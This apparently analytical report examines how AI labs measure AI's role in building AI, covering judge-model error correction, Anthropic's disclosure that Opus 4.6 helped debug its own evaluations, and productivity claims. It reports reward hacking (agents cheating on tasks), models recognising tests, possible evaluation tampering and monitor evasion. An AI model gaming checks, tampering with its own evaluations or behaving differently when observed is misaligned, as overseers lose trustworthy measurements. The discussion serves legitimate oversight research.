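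The speed of AI agents creates another difficulty. If an analyst compares two identical models on 200 measures, about ten will show a difference by chance that passes the usual 5% test of significance. An agent can find all ten in minutes and write a convincing paragraph about each. Checking whether such differences are real, usually with fresh data, still takes as long as it did before.

### How a judge model distorts a comparison

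A judge model can deal with meaning, but it can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a success or accept a failure. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If the model under test truly succeeds in a share *θ* of cases, the judge will on average report a success rate of

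$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first part counts the successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts the failures that it lets through.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. It passes 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 62%. This is close to the true rate of 60% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

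Now suppose a new model also gets 600 answers right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge fails only 70% of them. The judge passes 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, for a score of 66%. A developer could easily announce the four-point rise as progress, although the new model is no better.

A judge can also hide real progress. With the first judge, an improvement from 60% to 90% would appear as a rise from 62% to only 83%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The changeover comes at a true success rate of

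$$\frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

which is about 67% for the first judge. For a judge that recognises only 70% of failures, it is 75%.

### Correcting the judge

The remedy is for people to grade a sample of the same answers. The team then counts how often the judge agreed with them, separately for the right answers and the wrong ones, which gives estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the first equation for *θ*:

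$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the old model, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 60%. For the new model, it gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, which is also 60%, so the false improvement disappears.

It disappears only if the team measures the judge's errors again on the new model's answers. Human grading is expensive, so a team might be tempted to reuse the old error rates:

| Model | True success rate | Judge's score | Corrected with the old model's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
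|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| New | 60% | 66% | 65.7% | 60% |

Correcting with the old rates increases the false gain from four points to 5.7. The formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, a measure of the judge's quality called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks at random. The closer *J* is to 0, the more the formula magnifies any error in the rates.

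Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this happens with real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by two smaller models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. In biology, the *J* of Mistral Large was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Reusing the error rates from one model's answers for the other's produced a confident result that wrongly ranked the better model as worse.

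The results for mathematics were better, but still imperfect. The two models' true scores were within 0.3 points of each other, but the uncorrected scores from Mistral Large put them 4.6 points apart and in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model before trusting any comparison, which removes much of the saving that makes reuse attractive.

The sample also has to be fairly large. For the first judge above, the error formula in Lee and colleagues implies that 200 human grades, half on right answers and half on wrong ones, leave a margin of error of about seven points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. That margin is too wide to detect a four-point change. Reducing it to two points would require about 2,300 human grades for each model.

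If the team ignored the judge and had people grade 2,300 random answers, the margin would also be about two points. So with a judge of this quality, the correction saves no human work unless the team can safely reuse the error rates. A better judge would help, as would a better method such as PPI++, which starts from the success rate in the human-graded sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's score on the whole test and its score on that sample. With this judge, PPI++ would need about half as many human grades.

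Readers cannot make any of these corrections when developers report only a judge's raw score, which Fiedler describes as common practice. The same applies to OpenAI's regex classifiers, which, like any grader, have a sensitivity and a specificity.

### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge's error rates might also depend on who made the model under test. Anthropic often has Claude review the behaviour of other Claude models, so it tested whether Claude is more lenient when told that the work is Claude's. It gave the judges records of agents' work, and in some of them the agent had done something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another leading model, but all the records came from a model that was not among the judges.

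Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave higher safety scores to records labelled as Claude's, especially when a system message reminded them that they were Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a difference of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

If it was spread evenly, a difference that small would matter only when two models were very close. But an average of 0.2 could also come from a judge favouring one record in ten by two points, and those could be the serious cases. As Anthropic acknowledges, the test also measures the effect of a label, not whether a judge recognises Claude's writing without one. In the second part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, his 2026 review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a judge able to tell who wrote a record could see that the label was false, which would invalidate the test.

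Measuring a judge's errors against an answer key avoids the problem of labels, and Fiedler's data allow a rough check. The Gemma judge was much worse at grading biology answers from its relative Gemma 3 than those from Qwen, with a *J* of 0.18 against 0.53. Gemma 3's biology answers being harder to grade is a more likely explanation than family bias, because Mistral Large, a judge related to neither model, had nearly as big a gap.

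Using judges from several companies is a simple precaution against bias in any one of them. When Anthropic compared its models with other developers' models, it had Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 score every conversation and averaged the three scores. If only one of them favours Claude, averaging cuts the effect to a third. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all three make, such as accepting the same persuasive wrong answer. In Anthropic's larger audit, which covers only Claude models, Opus 4.5 was the sole judge.

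### Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6

In one paragraph of section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic writes that its evaluation process increasingly relies on its own models. Working under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems.

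Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures its capabilities. It did not consider the risk significant in this case because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Anthropic was more concerned about the future. It warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, or rely on a model for work that affects whether an evaluation can be trusted. It said it was monitoring this and developing safeguards, but did not describe the safeguards. It also did not say which evaluations the model had worked on, how many of the model's changes staff accepted, or whether anyone had read all of those changes.

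Tampering can be subtle. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a slightly shorter time limit would make some tasks fail, and might bring the score just below a threshold that requires extra safeguards. A reviewer would see an ordinary change to a setting. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and uses the highest score, which helps guard against a single weak snapshot but would not prevent this problem, because the same time limit would apply to all of them.

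Honest mistakes could have the same effect, and they are more likely. The card's closest measure of debugging skill is OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in the systems of a telecoms company, a bank and an online marketplace. Opus 4.6 fully identified the cause in 117 cases, about 35%, and scored zero in 136. Test software may be easier to debug than these systems. Engineers can also correct a wrong diagnosis if they have time, but Anthropic says they were short of time.

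Refusing the model's help would also have been risky. A bug that makes tasks fail makes a model seem less capable than it is, so leaving the bug in place could make a dangerous model look safe. Without Claude's help, the bug might not have been fixed before the release.

### The replies

The first part of Mowshowitz's review collects several reactions. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, called the disclosure "wild" and credited Anthropic for publishing it. He argued that transparency is no substitute for oversight, and asked for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but he worried that testing was becoming less rigorous and less independent as models got closer to important thresholds, when it should be becoming more so. He also warned against simply punishing the most transparent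 company. He wrote that people should be more alarmed if it stopped disclosing such things, and that other companies already don't disclose them.

Mowshowitz thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but he had lost confidence that the same procedures would reveal a problem with a more capable successor. He pointed out that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's announcement presents that work as an achievement and mentions no risk to the evaluations.

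### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's second reason is arguably circular. Anthropic found no evidence of bad goals, but it looked with evaluations that ran on software the model may have repaired.

Opus 4.6 did not grade itself in the main audit, so the process was not fully circular. A version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training held about 2,400 test conversations with each model and scored them. However, Anthropic does not rule out that Opus 4.6 had worked on the software behind the audit. People also saw only part of the results. In a separate check for deliberate underperformance, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher read those that it flagged. The researcher could count the false alarms but not the cases Sonnet missed, because nobody systematically read the records that it had passed.

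Two other Anthropic tests more closely resemble the work in question. In one, Opus 4.6 had to write a classifier for internal use in a scenario designed to make it dislike the classifier's purpose. It never sabotaged the code, whereas the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. In the other, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to rerun 9,000 past Claude Code requests from its own staff and found no sabotage. If its checks would have caught every case, the true rate is probably below one in 3,000. But Anthropic ran both tests itself and used its own software to determine what counted as sabotage.

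Anthropic's first reason is a judgement about how training works, so it does not depend on testing Opus 4.6. But it is a general expectation, and could be wrong about this model even if it is right about most. So the best answer to the objection would be evidence from people who used their own tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside a lab. It found no instances, but it had only three working days with an early snapshot, and the model could often recognise tests. When shown a simulated conversation and a real one, Opus 4.6 identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only during tests. The institute listed this among the limits of its results.

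Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received one early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. However, because the model so often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had more time after the release. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but disagrees with some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its assessment. METR was "uncertain" about this because the model could recognise artificial scenarios. This claim matters most for the objection, because finding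 no bad goals is reassuring only if the assessment would have detected any that existed.

In its own measurements of how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR cautions that it did not check the two models in the same way. Cheating on a task is far from a plan to deceive Anthropic, but it is a realistic way for a test repair to go wrong, because an agent told to make a failing evaluation work could change the check instead of fixing the fault.

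Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws in one of its experiments, SHADE-Arena, which measures how well a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Because of these flaws, Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than the published score suggests. METR was therefore slightly less worried about the model, but it now thought other experiments were more likely to contain undiscovered errors, which made it slightly more worried about the tests. METR does not suggest that Claude caused the flaws.

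The review also relies on the public's use of Opus 4.6, which by March 2026 had gone on for weeks without a major incident. METR writes that it would have been less confident without this record. The record is good evidence that the model does not have dramatic and dangerous goals. It is much weaker evidence about the test software, because ordinary users do not give Claude access to Anthropic's evaluations.

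Outside organisations also produced some of the card's capability scores. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Opus 4.6 on its private reasoning puzzles, Vals AI tested it on financial research, and Artificial Analysis tested it on professional tasks. The model did very well on all three, so its high scores were not simply a product of Anthropic's software. None of the three tests covers dangerous capabilities or hidden goals.

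Together, this evidence makes deliberate tampering by Opus 4.6 unlikely, but it does not rule out ordinary mistakes in the repairs. The best way to check for those would be to read the changes, or to rerun the important evaluations on a copy of the software that the model had never edited. Anthropic does not report having done either. METR recommended that Anthropic deliberately try to defeat its own code review, use several different models together with people for important checks, and extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly all use. Monitoring a random tenth of sessions would miss any single bad session 90% of the time, and would miss all of ten bad sessions about a third of the time.

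### What changed later in 2026

By Anthropic's own account, its first reason has since weakened. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far, but added that staff used it more autonomously than any earlier model and that it sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. In July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, as very low. By the time of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its rating to low, explaining that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

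## How much work the models do and how much time it saves

A lab can easily count the hours its agents run and the code they write, but it is much harder to work out how much sooner the next model is ready as a result. Most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are about hours, code and completed tasks.

### How much OpenAI's agents run

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running in parallel for two hours use one agent-workday. The ratio was below one until June.

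By October, each researcher accounted for 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Because this figure counts weekends, the increase since September is larger than it looks. If researchers work five days in seven, it comes to about eight agent-workdays per day of human work.

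An agent and a person don't get the same amount done in a day. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in safety research, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of computation.

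That is 100 agent-workdays compared with about ten human workdays. The agents got a far better result, but they had ten times as long, and the people might have done much better with another 90 workdays. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This comparison cannot establish how many agent-workdays equal one human workday, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 does not mean that agents do three quarters of the research.

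Spending has risen even faster than running time. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August. TechRadar reports $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. Over the same period, daily use at the 90th percentile rose from $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000, about ten times the median. Very few people in the organisation may therefore use close to the average amount.

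Spending measures the input to research, so it can rise without any increase in output. A researcher who spends more might be delegating more tasks, but might also be running five agents on the same task and keeping the best answer, or using a more expensive model.

### Which tasks the agents finish

Success rates are closer to a measure of useful work. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The rates by kind of work come from OpenAI, TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

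| Kind of work | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

Communication and analysis are broad categories, measured from August to October, while most of the other rows cover a single kind of task. The agents do best when they have to produce a report or an answer, and worst when they have to write code that fits into a large existing system. Monitoring may also be easier than it sounds, because most runs are uneventful most of the time. If an agent gets credit for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong, it can score well without diagnosing many faults.

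These rates are estimates. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The classifier can make the same mistakes as any judge model.

The September charts also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 20 out of 100 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed at 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks. The true success rate is then about 37% if all the uncertain tasks failed and 57% if they all succeeded. It is probably somewhere in between, and it may be below 46%, because tasks with unclear results may well be the ones that went badly.

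A more serious difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, with no change in either rate. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 26%. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and monitoring makes up 40% of the tasks by October, the overall rate rises to 44%.

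OpenAI's comparison groups tasks by length, which avoids the simplest version of this problem, but a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task still fall into the same group. The comparison could also hide some of a better model's improvement, because researchers who trust the model may give it harder work.

Another difference is that the September charts count tasks completed with human help as successes, while the November rates are for agents working alone. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention.

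Even a reliable success rate does not say how much time people save, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a task would take a researcher *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *q*, and checking its work takes *c* hours whether or not it succeeded. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

$$c + (1-q)T$$

Delegating saves time only if *c* is less than *qT*. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, checking has to take less than about 83 minutes. If it takes half an hour, the average saving is 53 minutes. For a serving-code task of the same length, the success rate is 25%, so checking has to take less than 45 minutes. That could be difficult, since an engineer may need to understand most of the code to know whether it is right.

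This is too pessimistic when a failed attempt contains something useful, and too optimistic when the researcher accepts a failure by mistake. Researchers also do other things while an agent works, so they may be happy to delegate a task that saves them only a little time.

### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The count covers lines that reached production code. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

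In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic writes that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

If an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800, and Claude wrote 80% of them, up to 160 lines are not credited to Claude. That would be more than the engineer merged before, which is odd at a company where one employee says they have not written any code for about five months. The likely explanation, given in Anthropic's footnote, is that the remaining lines include code generated by ordinary software and some of Claude's code that the attribution system misses. Claude's share is therefore probably higher than 80%. The eightfold increase in merged lines also overstates how much more engineers get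 done.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research the extra code allows. Thomas Kwa works at METR but was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of one half. Eight times as much code then gives

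$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times as much research. The result changes surprisingly little if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work.

The estimate changes more if Claude's code is worth less per line. METR once found that developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. A version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code then gives 1.8 to 2.1 times as much research. Researchers may also write things that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a tool at METR that diagrams every dependency between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

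Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's code in its public Codex repository. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change there without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

In September, Anthropic published a measure that covers more than code. It uses Slack messages and other internal records to rate the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work had reached level 5, where no person takes part. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated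 work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate for Claude Code on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up by 50 percentage points in six months. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 35% for longer tasks, because Anthropic groups its tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by length, and each company grades its own sessions. At Anthropic, a Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate could be too high if some users give up without complaining.

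### What people estimate and what trials measure

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

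METR has reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

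The trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are very old models, so its 19% figure is almost no guide to AI research in late 2026. The gap between perceived and actual speed is more likely to persist. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether better tools make the error larger or smaller.

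METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. People who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long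 each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether AI sped up some tasks more than others. The overall speedup was 6%, and it was 12% for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So they were right that AI would help more with those tasks, but the speedup was still small. It might have been far larger for the tasks that they never submitted.

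Trials of this kind are becoming impractical for the people whose productivity matters most here, because researchers who spend $2,400 a day on agents are unlikely to give them up at random. METR therefore tried to improve its survey questions. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording.

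The difference makes sense if people use AI for more tasks that are quick but not very important. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day may not have needed one. The value figures could still be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown, although most of them did different work from the trial's participants. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who answered ten or more on at least two questions about value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

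OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that would rather have 60% of its people with agents than all of its people without them must think that agents make each person at least 1.67 times (1/0.6) as productive, a minimum well below a fourfold gain.

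The question was hypothetical. Researchers might have named a lower figure out of loyalty to their colleagues, or a higher one because they are no longer used to working without agents. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 out of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This is impressive if they are right, but it compares the model with one extra engineer, so it is weak evidence of how fast the whole team works.

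### Why saved effort exceeds saved time

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which coding takes four. An agent makes the coding four times as fast, so it now takes one week. The team has saved 75% of its effort on coding, but the project still takes seven weeks, which makes it only 1.43 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with 40% of the work sped up fourfold:

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/4} \approx 1.43$$

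Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so it could be at most 1.67 times as fast. The saving may also be less than three weeks if the team used to write some of that code while waiting for an experiment to finish, because writing it faster would not shorten the wait.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but people change their lists when some tasks become faster. Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code to show this. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, a team could never produce more than twice as much code, because the other work would take as long as before. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so they must be doing a different mix of tasks. Some of the additional code is presumably valuable, which is how Kwa arrives at a gain of 2.8 when Amdahl's law would allow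 at most 2.

When researchers work faster, research speeds up by less than they do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research could be roughly proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, researchers working 2.83 times as fast would make research 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

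In March, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from AI, but in April the company judged that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. By October, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated an average gain of around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these answers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two estimates have different baselines, because the staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, while METR compared the company with its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when it already had some AI.

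Computing power is the bottleneck that agents can do least about. They can make an experiment more efficient, but one that needs a thousand GPUs for a week still has to wait until they are free. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting when the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons on August 7. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to RL on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved other RL work onto the free GPUs quickly enough to make up for about 85% of the drop.

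Code review is a bottleneck because reading code has not become eight times as fast. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes would need eight hours to review eight times as much with the same care. A team can have a model do some of the reviewing, as Anthropic does, or read less carefully, but both options make it more likely that a mistake gets through.

People also still largely decide which experiments to run. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. Counting text understates planning, since a decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence. But researchers also told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem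 and written the scoring rules. Agents can even make choosing harder, as at Anthropic, where staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. AI models had helped to implement those ideas.

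Some of the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

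The second pretraining researcher's case shows how hard it is to assign credit. If an idea fails until somebody changes it, the change may matter as much as the idea. Researchers also have a motive to remember the important part as their own, and they may not notice when a model's suggestion from weeks earlier prompted their thinking. But a model that has read a researcher's notes can also repeat the researcher's idea in better words and get the credit.

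The evidence for a change between the two models comes from a few people's recollections, all from one area of research, so it is weak evidence of a trend. It does suggest that models first contribute to ideas by improving other people's, which a table of completed tasks would not show. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

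## What the public record can confirm

Nearly every figure on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a company that sells the models. Outsiders cannot read the session logs behind these figures. They do have some public code, the weights of MiniMax's M2.7 and a graph OpenAI published in November 2026, and they can use each to test a different part of the labs' claims.

### Four claims in one

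When a lab says that a model helped to create itself, it is making four claims at once:

- **Use:** staff used a model for the work. Session logs would show this, as would testimony from enough employees.
- **Version:** they used the model in the announcement and not its predecessor. The logs would have to record which checkpoint answered each request.
- **Effect:** the model's work changed the result. This takes a list of the changes that staff accepted, and a test with and without them.
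- **Speed:** development went faster than it otherwise would have. This takes a comparison with a project that never happened.

A lab can be right that its engineers used a model but wrong that the model had an effect, or right about the effect but wrong that it sped up the work. For example, engineers who threw away every fix that Codex proposed would have used it without effect. If they accepted a fix that a colleague would have found the same afternoon, Codex had an effect but saved hardly any time. A gain in speed is the hardest of the three to establish, even from inside a lab, and METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run an experiment that measures it accurately.

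| Claim | GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniMax M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | OpenAI gives examples but no logs | MiniMax describes a daily workflow but gives no logs | Anthropic discloses it in the system card but gives no logs |
| Version | Unclear, because OpenAI credits "early versions", Codex and the model by turns | "An internal version" built the research harness | Anthropic names Opus 4.6 but no checkpoint |
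| Effect | OpenAI names no fault that Codex fixed in the training run | MiniMax reports a 30% gain on an internal test but no starting score | Anthropic mentions fixes to its test software but does not list them |
| Speed | OpenAI claims "powerful acceleration" but gives no comparison | MiniMax claims faster delivery but gives no comparison | Anthropic does not say how much sooner the tests were ready |

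There is little reason to doubt the first row. All three companies build their models for this kind of work, and programmers elsewhere use them for it, so the labs' own engineers probably do too. Outside evidence would be most useful for the other rows.

### What public code records

OpenAI develops the Codex command-line tool in a public repository, so anyone can read its code and change history. Each change comes with a date, a message, an author's name and the lines added or removed.

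The name attached to a code change is the least reliable part of the record. Git, which keeps this history, accepts whatever name a user's computer supplies. An agent working on an engineer's machine will normally submit code under the engineer's name. Some tools add a credit (Claude Code can list Claude as a co-author), but users can turn it off, and it can disappear when a team combines several changes into one. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's code, even though Anthropic can see far more than an outsider.

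Even an accurate label records who typed the code, which may not be who solved the problem. For example, fixing Codex's cache by sorting its tools by name took very little code. The hard part was working out why the cache kept missing, and the history would look the same whether a person or an agent had done that. A label can also credit an agent with a repair that an engineer worked out and dictated to it.

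Public code is better evidence of a change's effect, because anyone can run the software from before and after the change and measure the difference, whoever wrote it. But the Codex repository contains the tool that people install, not the code that trains OpenAI's models, so it cannot confirm the claim about debugging the training run. Epoch AI's estimates of how long the repository's changes would have taken an engineer cannot confirm that claim either.

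The NanoGPT speedrun, a hobby project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, comes closer to the evidence an outsider would want. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 documented steps. Each step has a measured gain, and in April 2026 METR sorted the contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents.

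This record leaves out failures, though. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If the same is true inside a lab, a list of successful changes omits most of the work, including any that agents took over.

### Testing M2.7 from outside

MiniMax released M2.7's weights, so outsiders can test the model without the company's help. They can try to reproduce a result from MiniMax's announcement. The company entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from OpenAI's MLE Bench Lite benchmark and ran three 24-hour trials. It reported that the model won medals at an average rate of 66.6%.

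M2.7's 66.6% medal rate over three trials of 22 competitions works out to 44 medals in 66 attempts. The best trial won 15: nine gold, five silver and one bronze. If neither of the others won more, they must have won 15 and 14, which is very consistent. MiniMax lists GPT-5.4 at 71.2% and Opus 4.6 at 75.7%, which would be 47 and 50 medals over the same number of attempts, or three and six more than M2.7.

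Repeating the test takes little compute. Each competition needs only one modest GPU, and even if every competition gets its own 24 hours, three full trials take 1,584 GPU-hours, about as much as Olmo 3's pretraining used in an hour and a half. Running M2.7 itself takes additional compute, since models in the M2 series have about 230 billion weights, as Raschka notes.

The repeat would also need a harness like MiniMax's, which had the model write a short memory file after each round, criticise its own result and use both to plan the next attempt. Luck would affect the result too. If M2.7 had an independent two-in-three chance of a medal in each competition, its total in one trial would typically vary by about two medals, so a repeat with 12 or 13 medals would not show that MiniMax had exaggerated.

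If a repeat of the test won exactly 44 medals, it would confirm that the released model can prepare data, train small models and improve them without help, but not that an internal version did 30–50% of the RL team's workflow. Gemini 3.1 also scored 66.6% in MiniMax's own list, and that score doesn't show that Gemini helped to build M2.7.

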